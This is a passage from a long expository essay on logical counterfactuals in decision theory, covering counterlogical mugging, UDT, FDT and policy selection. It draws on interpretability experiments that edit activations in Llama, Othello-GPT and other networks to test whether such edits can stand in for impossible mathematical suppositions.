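In the other use, the predictor edits the agent. Suppose that the digit is 1 and the predictor must decide whether to hand over the 2 dollars. It runs a copy of the agent's network on the request for a dollar. Without an edit, the network would compute the digit, get 1, and perhaps treat the request as a mistake. The predictor therefore finds where the network stores the digit, overwrites the state there with the state for 0, and checks whether the copy pays. The fourth step gives an action, and the predictor can skip the fifth because it has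 no policies to compare.

The two uses can fail in different ways. An agent that edits its world model learns what the model implies, which may be nonsense if the model has learned nothing relevant to the impossible case. A bad edit of this kind misleads the agent about its own interests. When a predictor edits the agent, there is a definite fact about what the edited copy does, but the bet may be about a different fact. A bad edit can then deny an agent money it should have won, or reward an agent that would have refused.

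### From an edited run to different mathematics

The argument depends most on how the result is interpreted. A patched run is an ordinary event in a computer, and it changes neither pi nor any theorem about it. Proponents of the view must therefore justify the move from "with these activations overwritten, the agent pays" to "if the digit had been 0, the agent would have paid".

Causal abstraction justifies part of this reasoning. If tests show that the network implements an algorithm with a variable for the digit, then setting that variable shows what the algorithm does when its digit routine returns a different digit. The predictor may then conclude that the agent would have paid if its routine had returned 0. To conclude that the agent would have paid if the digit of pi had been 0, the predictor must also assume that the digit can affect the agent's choice only through that routine.

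The premise could be true for some agents. Suppose an agent computes the digit with one routine, and nothing else in it depends on the digit. Any sensible account of what this agent would do if the digit were 0 has to involve a change in the routine's output. The predictor can set that output to 0 and see what the agent does, without describing the rest of an impossible mathematics. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, but it is weaker if the agent checks the digit in a second way, or can inspect the steps of the calculation and see that they lead to 1.

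The premise is harder to meet for an agent that edits its own world model. The predictor has also computed the digit, and its behaviour depends on the result. Supposing that the digit is 0 should therefore change the model's prediction of what the predictor does, so the model needs a single variable that represents the digit wherever anyone computes it.

Defenders could also give up the claim about pi and define the counterfactual as whatever the edited model returns. They could then judge the definition by how well agents do when they use it, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories. That would avoid the metaphysics, but the definition would be of little use if two competent researchers found different variables and got different answers. All versions of the proposal also need the later layers to process the edited value as they would process one the network had computed,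 a requirement that researchers can test directly.

### False sums in a language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, comes close to testing the procedure on a false sum. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and gets 14. Later layers turn 14 into February. The addition happens in layer 18, at the last position in the text. Just before the addition, DAS could isolate the starting month and the number of months to add, each with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%.

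After layer 18 of Llama, researchers can still change the answer, but they can no longer cleanly change the starting month. The later layers therefore seem to work from the sum. This helps with the worry about the Stanford adder, where a swap that seemed to replace a sum might have replaced the two numbers being added.

The researchers took the sum from a plain addition prompt, such as 14 from "6+8=", and patched it into questions about months, weekdays and hours. A question about months should then get the answer "February", whatever its own sum was. The edited network gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the unedited network answers correctly. Patching from questions about months into addition prompts produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. It never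 made the network output a month.

The researchers also wrote new sums directly into the network. Llama represents a sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much as the hands of a clock represent the time. They learned these representations from addition prompts and used them to alter the sum in the other tasks. For "What is four months after March?" the true sum is 7. Changing it to 6 should make the network answer June instead of July, and edits like this tended to shift probability to the intended answer. The edit leaves the order of the months alone, and the later layers apply that order to a false sum, as the proposal requires. But the researchers had to make the altered signal ten times its natural size, which suggests that these representations alone may not override everything else in the network.

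Yudin (2026) independently repeated this last experiment in *Algorithms in a real LLM*. The edited network's top answer was the intended one 60% of the time for addition, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months. Chance would give 4% for addition and 14% for weekdays. Weaker edits worked better in the weekday and month tasks, and halving the strength raised the figure for months from 66% to 79%.

Yudin also found that the network contains spare copies of the sum. Deleting the known representations from eight layers at once reduced accuracy on weekdays from 69% to 29%, which is still twice the level of chance. An edit at one place may therefore leave the original sum intact somewhere else. Yudin tried making the same edit at five layers, but the success rate fell from 44% to 6% for weekdays and from 60% to zero for months, apparently because the combined change was far larger than anything that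 occurred in training.

Edits to single digits are less precise. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B represents each decimal digit of a number separately, as a point on a circle. Moving the point to the opposite side of the circle should change the digit by 5. For example, Levy and Geva gave the network the prompt "375 + 0 =" and edited the tens digit, which should produce 325. Over all the numbers from 0 to 999, the network gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close to it 47% to 50% of the time. Editing the number's overall size instead gave the exact number in fewer than 1% of cases. The circles clearly affect the output, but Levy and Geva allow that the network may represent numbers in other ways too. Their edit also changes a number that the network has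 read, not the result of a calculation, so it tests an ordinary counterfactual.

Finding the right variable can be difficult even when the network plainly contains it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a network on a task much like the one in counterlogical mugging. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network returns the digit at position D of N written in base B. It was right for 99.83% of new combinations of number and base. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. Simple readouts could recover every intermediate result of this method from the activations, and they recovered the quotient most clearly where D appears in the text.

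To test whether the network used the quotient, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from that place with values from another run. If the output positions were reading the quotient there, values from a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but they had no effect. Values from a run with a different D made the network give that run's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions were reading only D there, so a predictor that edited the quotient in that place would have changed a value that did not reach the answer by that route.

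### Real and supposed values

The argument from simplified models assumes that an agent can distinguish what it supposes from what it believes. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows that small language models can do this with everyday facts. The prompts give an object two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past, or "if things were different". Steele, Wen and Han used DAS to find a small subspace of the activations that controls which colour the network outputs.

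They then applied the subspace learned for one kind of context to the others. On their scale, 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect of a subspace on its own kind of context. The average was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. These networks seem to handle hypothetical values with much the same mechanism as remembered, believed or painted ones. That fits the idea that supposing is an ordinary ability that comes with modelling the world. But a cup could have been another colour, and the experiments do not include suppositions that contradict mathematics.

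In another experiment by Steele and colleagues, an edit passed one test and failed another. They gave Qwen a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One edit always changed the colour Qwen named but never changed the person. A second edit, learned separately, always changed the person but changed the colour only 32% of the time. The two were harder to separate in Falcon3, where the colour edit also changed the person in 49% of cases. A predictor that checked its edit by asking the agent for the digit might therefore get the answer "0" while the agent's decision still depended on a 1.

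### Boards that no game could produce

Some of the cleanest edits are to networks trained on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flipping any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random games. Although it was never shown the board, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The board position can be calculated from the list of moves, so changing the network's representation of the position while keeping the moves the same amounts to supposing that this calculation had a different result.

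Li and colleagues trained a readout to recover the contents of each square from the network's activations, then adjusted the activations until the readout showed a change to one square. In 1,000 of their tests, no legal game could reach the resulting board. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, and counted both wrong and missing moves as errors. The network made an average of 0.06 errors per board with the edit and 2.59 without it.

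Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got similar results with a simpler method. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and adding a fixed vector at each layer was enough to change the recorded owner. This left 0.10 errors per board, against 2.72 with no edit. They also noticed that from about the middle of the game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board. Editing the board still worked in the endgame, leaving about 0.11 errors per board. In *MetaOthello* (2026), where one network learned several versions of the rules, edits derived from one version worked about as well on boards from another.

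How well the edits work depends heavily on the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on Othello and on three simpler variants. They changed the colour of one disc and scored the network's predictions from −1, for a match with the old board, to +1, for a match with the new one. Under the standard rules, all three editing methods scored between 0.79 and 0.84, whether or not a legal game could reach the new board. In a variant where a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, only one method still worked, scoring 0.78 on reachable boards and 0.61 on unreachable ones.

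In another variant, Brodjian and colleagues kept the standard rule for placing discs but removed the flipping. Readouts still recovered the board perfectly, yet every editing method failed, with scores of −0.93 or lower. Under these rules each game fills in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The training games never showed what would happen if a disc on a given square had the other colour, and nothing in training required the network to represent colour separately from position.

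A single mathematical fact never varies either. A network that learns to compute many digits of pi is trained on both 0s and 1s, so training may favour representing the digit separately from the later computation that uses it. A network that has only memorised the digit in the bet is more like the one trained on checkerboards. It lacks a state for the predictor to copy, it may have no separate variable for the digit, and its later layers have never had to respond to the other value.

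## The view that decision theory should do without them

A network that has memorised a single digit of pi may have no separate variable for a predictor to edit. A very capable reasoner, by contrast, can work out the digit in so many ways that a predictor could hardly find them all. Some researchers conclude that counterlogicals do not exist, and look for other ways to do what UDT uses them for.

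### Many routes to one digit

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with the researcher Abram Demski, develops this difficulty using a *universal inductor*. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, which is given a growing list of proved theorems, a universal inductor takes no input. To get its probabilities for a particular theory, one conditions on the theory's theorems, and it then behaves like a logical inductor that was given them.

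Suppose an agent uses the probabilities that a universal inductor would reach if it ran forever. The agent sees the first n binary digits of pi and has to choose a policy for a counterlogical mugging on a much later digit. If p is the probability that the later digit is 1, the policy of paying is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent with p = ½ would pay, but if n is large enough, this agent is nearly certain of the later digit. Before it sees any digits, the inductor gives probability w to the whole infinite expansion of pi and probability q to the first n digits. A short program generates pi, so w is greater than zero. Given the first n digits, the probability that the sequence will continue as pi does is w/q. As n grows, q falls towards w, so this probability approaches 1.

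The agent adopts a policy of paying if that digit is 1, because paying is then worth about 2 dollars, and refuses if it is 0, because paying is then worth about −1 dollar. So it agrees to pay only when nobody will really ask it to. If the digit is 1, the predictor simulates the agent and tells it that the digit is 0, but the simulated agent still calculates a 1. It can infer that it is inside a counterlogical, where paying loses no real money, so it pays. The predictor then gives the real agent 2 dollars.

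This looks like cheating, because if the digit had been 0, the agent's calculation would surely have returned 0, and the predictor should simulate that instead. *Doubts about Updatelessness* replies that a universal inductor is surprisingly hard to deceive in this way, because its market includes every efficient trading program. Some traders calculate pi by well-known methods, and others by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and some estimate digits from random samples. One keeps checking its own operation and returns an error if anyone has changed a bit. A group of traders could even bet on an obscure sentence so that its price encodes the digits of pi for other traders to read.

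To make the digit 0 everywhere, the predictor would have to falsify all these calculations, then everything connected with them, and so on until it had changed all of mathematics. The essay compares this to asking what an algorithm would do if matrices had no singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factoring them. That question makes no sense because so many other properties of matrices would also have to change.

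The predictor could instead alter only the most obvious calculations of the digit and run everything else as usual. That would give a definite answer, but one that depended on which calculations the predictor found. Two agents could then receive different payments only because one computes the digit in a more obscure way. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair and that counterlogicals do not exist. It regards this kind of edit as tampering with the agent's prior. If someone simulated you with an implanted belief that the moon was about to hit the Earth, and treated you according to what the simulation did, you probably could not control the result.

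The universal inductor is an extreme case, because no computer could calculate the probabilities it would reach in the limit. It also models uncertainty about which theory is true, whereas UDT's argument for paying depends on uncertainty about the result of a calculation. A powerful universal inductor's probabilities include the digits of pi from the start, so we can learn little from its success at the bet about agents that don't know the digits at first. But the worry about multiple routes does not depend on the limit, and applies to any agent with enough ways to calculate or check the digit.

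### Updating on whatever the predictor leaves alone

The same essay uses a simpler bet to work out what an agent should do if a predictor changes some facts and preserves others. The mugging concerns the second of two bits, which has a 75% chance of matching the first. If the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always paying is worth 0.5 dollars, as in the original bet. An agent that looks at the first bit can do better. A policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 dollars when that bit is 1 and −0.25 dollars when it is 0, so the agent should pay only after seeing a 1. This is worth 0.625 dollars on average.

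This works only if the predictor keeps the first bit at its actual value when it supposes a different second bit. If the predictor changes the first bit too, the agent should choose its policy without looking. In general, an agent does better by choosing a policy only after learning everything that will stay the same in the predictor's supposition. The essay proves this for ordinary probabilities and suggests that something similar holds for mathematical facts, though the proof does not quite carry over.

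So an agent cannot tell how updateless it should be about mathematics until it knows what the predictor's edit will leave unchanged. If a predictor overwrites one variable in a network, the agent should use whatever the edit leaves unchanged. The essay concludes from this that these problems are about controlling the predictor's computation, and that the agent need not care about mathematically impossible worlds.

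### Editing a bounded network

A defender of the proposal can reply that no trained network contains every efficient program. A network has a fixed number of layers and may calculate a digit in only one or two places. A predictor that finds those places can overwrite the digit there without changing the rest of the network's mathematics.

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* similarly argues that one kind of counterfactual about physical objects is already well defined, because we can replace one chunk of atoms with another and see what follows. The difficulty is in abstraction, which means finding the chunk that corresponds to what we wanted to vary. Overwriting a network's activations is just as well defined, and finding the right activations to overwrite is difficult for the same reason.

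The reply also avoids the contradictions that come from adding a supposition to everything one already knows. Take the claim "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". If we add "the vase is not broken" to a list of facts that still includes "the vase is broken", we can derive anything, so we first remove "the vase is broken" and whatever implies it, and then reason normally. But different removals can lead to different conclusions. An engineer may be happy to choose among them, but the choice matters a good deal to an agent whose payment depends on it.

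This defence concedes a lot, because it makes the counterfactual depend on how a particular network would respond to a particular change. Two networks that give the same answers to every question might therefore still have different counterfactuals. The defence also gets weaker as agents become more capable, because a better reasoner can usually check a result in more ways. Yudin found that even Llama-3.1-8B, which is far from an ideal reasoner, keeps spare copies of a simple sum. A network that detects a conflict between an edited value and its other calculations might also act differently for that reason. Experiments with implanted beliefs are somewhat relevant to this possibility.

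The thought experiments usually concern very capable agents, which raises the question of whether decision theory could do without counterlogicals. A replacement would have to let an agent compare actions that its program will not take, and specify what happens when a predictor's bet depends on a false mathematical statement.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. But when it acted, it thought it could have taken Y. If that means there is a possible world in which A returns Y on the same observations, that world contains a contradiction.

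According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y; there are only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. While deciding, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can consider statements such as "if I take Y, I will get at least 10" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. These are ordinary "if … then" statements, and they are useful only until the robot knows its choice, because every statement about an action it did not take is then trivially true. The proof search that Soares and Fallenstein examined works in much the same way.

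One difficulty is that agents with different amounts of computing power will disagree. A robot that has not yet predicted its own choice can compare two actions, while an observer who has already run the robot's code sees only one, and so has a hard time saying whether the robot chose well. Nonrealism also has the problem of spurious counterfactuals. A common defence is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent must immediately take any action that it proves it will not take. This prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will do, but the rule fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, described below. Some researchers would replace the "if … then" statements with conditional probabilities, and treat these as basic quantities instead of ratios. An agent could then have sensible expectations for an action even after becoming certain that it will not take that action.

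According to nonrealism, there is no correct account of what the agent in counterlogical mugging would have done if the digit had been 0. There is only the procedure the predictor happens to use. An edited run of the agent's network would be one possible procedure, no more correct than any other.

### Policy-dependent source code

Another approach keeps some counterfactuals but makes them about which code the robot has. If the robot had taken Y after making the same observations, it would have been following a different policy. The same code cannot produce two different policies, so the robot would have had different code, say B, and would have seen that its code was B. The mistake was to suppose that the robot could take Y and still find that its code was A. The corrected story is possible because programmers could have written B.

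This version, *policy-dependent source code*, also blocks the bad proof in the five-and-ten problem, which relies on what the agent's actual code returns. An agent that accepts this approach expects to have different code if it takes the other action. It can therefore still evaluate that action after proving that its present code won't take it, and it does not need the chicken rule.

The drawback is that what an agent sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. This conflicts with the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier events and actions. The past would also have to differ. If the robot's code was B, its programmers must have typed something else, and explaining that eventually requires different random events, initial conditions, or even laws of physics. It is also unclear which code should replace A, since countless programs would take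 Y.

A more serious objection is that worlds with different code might differ in ways that mislead the agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To evaluate right, it imagines a version of itself that would go right despite this experience. Such a version may be most likely to exist in a world where right gives a reward of 100. In one version of the objection, the agent imagines programs with a built-in exception, such as "go right on the tenth turn". If a tenth of the worlds that contain such programs happen to be extremely good, the agent may keep going right to imitate the agents in those worlds, and might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Defenders reply that it would be even stranger for an unchanged program that reliably picks the better option to pick the worse one.

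We could keep the change as small as possible by supposing that the robot would have had a program A′, identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. A patched network fits this description fairly well. We can treat the patched run as an ordinary result of a slightly different network, rather than an impossible result of the original one. This works for the first job, comparing an agent's possible actions, but not for the digit of pi, because no programmer could have given pi a different digit.

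### Learning counterfactuals from experience

An agent might try to learn what its alternatives lead to by occasionally choosing them at random, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. Like the job applicant who experiments with theft, it would learn only what happens when it acts *unpredictably*. *Predictable Exploration* notes that this matters in Newcomb's problem too. An agent that normally takes one box, but takes both on a rare random trial, gets $1,001,000. Its experience then favours two-boxing, but if it makes this a habit, the predictor will leave box B empty.

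The obvious remedy, exploring in a way that others can predict, has two problems. If the agent can also predict its exploration, it knows which action it will take, and its expectations for the other actions may be undefined or unreliable. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates invites its opponent to defect, so it would probably learn to defect too.

*Predictable Exploration* suggests exploring whole policies instead of single actions. For example, an agent could cooperate with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's. An opponent that recognises this policy has a reason to cooperate, and the explorer could learn that the policy works. But simple opponents would still defect, and a shrewd one might hold out for more generous terms.

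Exploration can also lead to real failures. In a discussion of *What would I do?*, which concerns agents that predict their own choices, one participant observes that a logical inductor must sometimes accept such failures to avoid spurious counterfactuals.

An agent might avoid some of these drawbacks by learning from other agents. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a sequence of agents, each of which learns from the record of its predecessors. The traders in a Garrabrant inductor (another name for a logical inductor) predict what the world will be like for each action an agent could take. They are scored on their predictions for the actions that earlier agents took, and the current agent uses their predictions to compare its options. If no earlier agent took an action, the predictions about it have never been scored and could be badly wrong.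 Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it only as a baseline.

It is also hard to decide whose experience counts. If one person faces Newcomb's problem in a yellow shirt and another in a red shirt, each should be able to learn from the other, because shirt colour makes no difference. But "makes no difference" sounds like a counterfactual claim, and the comparison was meant to explain counterfactuals. One could try to learn by induction from past cases which features make no difference, but that requires deciding which cases are alike.

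Nobody has ever faced a bet on a digit of pi when that digit had a different value. An agent could, however, have experience of bets on other digits, some of them 0 and some 1. Using those bets as evidence resembles patching in a network's state for a different n. Both methods assume that what happens when one digit is 0 is a fair guide to what would have happened if another digit had been 0.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

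One way to make exploration predictable to others but not to the agent is to have the agent decide early, when it has thought less than they have. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) builds a general method from this idea. Let Pₙ be the probabilities a logical inductor assigns after n steps, and let f(n) be a number of steps much smaller than n.

1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. Use its probabilities to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
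3. Continue running the inductor to step n.
4. Apply the chosen policy to the new probabilities.

In counterlogical mugging, the early inductor cannot calculate the digit and gives each value a probability of about one half, so it chooses to pay. By step n the inductor may know that the digit is 0, but the policy is already fixed. The agent uses the beliefs it had before it did the calculation, so nobody has to describe a world with different mathematics.

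The method also solves the five-and-ten problem, because the agent eventually learns the value of each policy by exploring. It handles a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. If the agent waits to decide until it has worked this out, it sees that the contents of the boxes are fixed and takes both. If it chooses early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, it can settle on one-boxing and get the million.

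If the agent waits too long to choose a policy, it will already know the digit, but if it chooses too soon, its beliefs may be nonsense. A slower-growing f lets the agent accept bets on easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies and has to take wilder possibilities seriously. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no rule for choosing f and calls the method a dirty trick.

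The method also fails in Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the agent can then prove it, much as in the five-and-ten problem, and from then on it crosses only when exploring. Delaying the growth of f only postpones this, because any early stage that keeps growing will eventually find the proof.

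Its treatment of counterfactuals may matter more for the proposal than either defect. Someone outside a decision problem can treat it as a function, insert different agents, and see how each fares. The agent inside can't do this, but it can get something similar by going back to an earlier state of its beliefs. Different earlier states give somewhat different answers, and none is the correct one. If that is right, an edited network might supply one more useful set of answers without settling what the counterfactual really is.

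*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) tries to turn one of these earlier states into a definition. To find the probability of φ if ψ were true, it takes an earlier stage k and some variable Y that the earlier stage treats as independent of ψ:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = the sum over y of Pₖ(φ | ψ and Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y).

The earlier stage supplies the connection between ψ and φ, and the later stage supplies current knowledge of Y. This resembles an intervention, which also keeps whatever does not depend on the altered variable. The author later added a warning that the article has major flaws.

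### Whether to be updateless about mathematics

Policy selection commits the agent to its early judgement, and some researchers doubt that this is desirable. They see a trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that learns a digit of pi can use it to solve other problems. But if it lets the digit affect its response to the mugger, it loses the benefit of coordinating with versions of itself that it considered possible before it learned the digit.

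The same conflict can arise without a mathematical bet. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or back down, and both do badly if both are aggressive. A player that waits to see whether the other is aggressive can avoid a collision, but an opponent that knows this can force it to back down by being aggressive. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about the other. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes two updateless agents as racing to make the most uninformed decision. It adds that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs, which are the ones these agents rely on.

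Defenders of updatelessness reply that it never requires ignorance, because an updateless agent can learn anything it likes and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. The critics accept this but object that the earlier self still has to decide which information should influence which actions, and may decide badly because it knows so little. Learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore does not help, since that choice would depend on what the agent had learned.

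If Omega tosses a coin once and then repeats the counterfactual mugging every week, forever, with the same toss and the same stakes of $100 and $10,000, UDT's calculation is the same each week. An agent that pays once should therefore keep paying, losing $100 every week. Many people who would pay the first time may no longer want to by the hundredth week, perhaps even more so if the bet is on a digit of pi.

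A deeper problem is that an agent that never updates cannot dismiss the imaginary worlds in its prior. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world where lizards richly reward anyone with a policy of updating. The agent may then refuse muggings on Earth for the sake of lizards that do not exist. A prior broad enough to learn from will probably include many such possibilities.

An example shows how this can stop UDT from learning. An agent thinks it equally likely that only rainbows are valuable or that only puppies are. It can make rainbows worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, or puppies worth 90 if puppies are. Suppose first that the value under each hypothesis depends only on what the agent makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. Finding out which is valuable and then making it has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an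 expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Now suppose that the value under each hypothesis also depends on what the agent makes in the other world. Finding out first still gives 95, but always making rainbows gives 0.5 × 200 = 100. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable.

One response is to require *eventual learning*. At time t, the agent applies UDT to the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), where f grows without limit. It remains updateless about recent discoveries but updates on older ones, so it eventually stops paying for the same coin toss.

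Another response treats the agent's possible situations as parties to a bargain. Suppose that Omega will ask five times and the agent starts with $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars in one situation and 500 + 10,000k in the other. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of the two amounts, so the agent pays twice. This gives 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000, compared with 6,100,000 for paying three times and zero for paying every time. It is not obvious why the losing side would accept even two payments, since it gets nothing in return unless the deal is part of a larger one.

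Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider a narrower kind of revision. An agent may commit to a plan before it has thought of some relevant possibility. When their open-minded agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it revises its prior and follows the plan that would have been best under the revised prior. They answer the objection that breaking a commitment throws away value by arguing that the agent loses no *expected* value in the relevant sense, because it does what it would have chosen with its present awareness. But they also show that an agent whose awareness grows cannot always be both optimal in this sense and safe from exploitation. They prefer the optimal version, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

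Critics say this is only a search for better compromises and doesn't remove the trade-off. Defenders answer that it would be arbitrary for an agent to assume that revising its plan will do harm if it knows of no particular reason why it would.

A simpler compromise is to be updateless about observations and update fully on calculations. Such an agent pays when the mugging uses a coin, but refuses when it has calculated that the digit is 0. It never has a strategic reason to avoid thinking. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* leans towards this view, but admits discomfort at treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. They are also hard to separate, since an agent that reads a digit from a calculator's screen learns the result of a calculation by making an observation.

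Under this compromise, the agent gives up the gains from counterlogical mugging, and UDT no longer requires it to suppose that a known digit is different. The agent must still work out what would follow from each possible output of its own decision function. In Newcomb's problem or the twin prisoner's dilemma, this depends on which other systems compute that function.

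## When two systems run the same computation

An FDT agent has to know that it has a twin before it can choose to cooperate with it. Two systems are subjunctively dependent only if they compute the same function, though their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this dependence from coincidence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The idea works only if there is a fact about which function a given machine computes.

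### A calculator with its signs reversed

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) denies that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same computation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not, so for 2 + 2 it shows −4. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which adds the numbers and then negates the result. If people in that country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation of the inputs and outputs could decide between these descriptions.

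MacAskill applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates the agent, whether she ran the agent's algorithm depends on how one reads the simulation's symbols. Whether FDT would recommend taking one box or two therefore depends on that reading as well. He also doubts that a theory of computation would help, because most such theories let one physical process run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision procedure, supposing a different decision would also mean supposing a different economy.

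One reply is that FDT doesn't need to classify two systems as running the "same algorithm". When *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) revived the objection, a defender answered that the test is whether knowing one system's output helps you work out the other's. This test sounds odd for calculators, since anyone can do the sum, but an agent that is still deliberating does not know its own output.

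The defender gave an example in which two players run the same decision program. One copy is written in C and the other in a language that swaps capital and small letters. One player sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. One of them, the agent, supposes that its program outputs "cooperate". Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation gives another valid record, so the program also cooperates in the other room. Translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so the other player cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if the agent defects, the other player also defects, so the agent chooses to cooperate.

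The rooms are a bigger problem than the languages, because FDT's formula sets the function's output for one particular input and the two players have different inputs. *On Functional Decision Theory* asks whether supposing a different FDT answer to one problem should leave its answers to other problems fixed. If they all stay fixed, supposing a different choice by the player in one room doesn't change the choice of the player in the other. If they can vary, an agent could choose an act for its effects in a different kind of problem. The essay also describes someone who knows that having children would make them miserable, but whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person might not exist, so FDT recommends having them. This reasoning depends a good deal on whether father and child have the same input.

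The argument about the rooms answers this question where there is a suitable symmetry. But it resembles the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein examined and has a similar weakness. If an agent can prove which move it will make, it can derive anything by assuming it will make the other move.

Another defender said that the foreign calculator computes the ordinary sum and then adds a minus sign, so both calculators depend on the sum. A critic replied that one could equally describe the ordinary calculator as finding the foreign result and dropping the sign. FDT doesn't require choosing between these descriptions, because its graph can have one node for the sum and an arrow to each display, with one arrow reversing the sign. If 2 + 2 were 5, the displays would show 5 and −5.

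The same goes for a player who always does the opposite of what the agent does. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so FDT defects, whatever one calls the other player's algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's response to the simulation determines how the simulation's symbols affect the payoff. So reversed signs do not make FDT's advice indeterminate. The economy is a harder case because the dispute there is about whether to draw an arrow at all.

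Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the indeterminacy affects other decision theories too. He said that EDT, for example, has serious trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. Even if he is right, his reply doesn't settle which arrows an FDT agent should draw.

### Finding the computation in the world

The *Game of Life* is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can work as computers and run programs. In an online discussion of counterfactuals for FDT, a critic asked what would count as a subprogram in such a world, and whether a definition that mentioned only cells would also pick out the parts of a program running on one of these computers. The reply was that the problem is deep but not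 new, because an FDT agent already has to find its function wherever the world computes it, including inside a Game of Life simulation.

A predictor might search for a proof of what the agent's program will output instead of running the program. Defenders of FDT often want this to count as dependence, although a proof search goes through quite different steps from the program.

MacAskill suggests other predictors that use cruder methods. One knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. He argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how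 the predictor worked.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, which requires interventions on the system to match interventions on the algorithm. The system may first need a *translation*, which re-expresses its state in new variables without losing information. The paper does not discuss FDT, so applying its account to decision problems goes beyond what it covers.

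Both calculators abstract to an algorithm that adds two numbers. The ordinary calculator does so under a map that reads the display as it stands, and the foreign calculator does so under a map that reverses the sign. Whatever keys someone presses, translating the foreign calculator's display gives the right sum, and overwriting that display with −9 corresponds to setting the sum to 9. But if the maps are exchanged, both calculators also abstract to an algorithm that adds two numbers and negates the result. Each of MacAskill's descriptions is correct under some map, so we need to decide which maps to allow.

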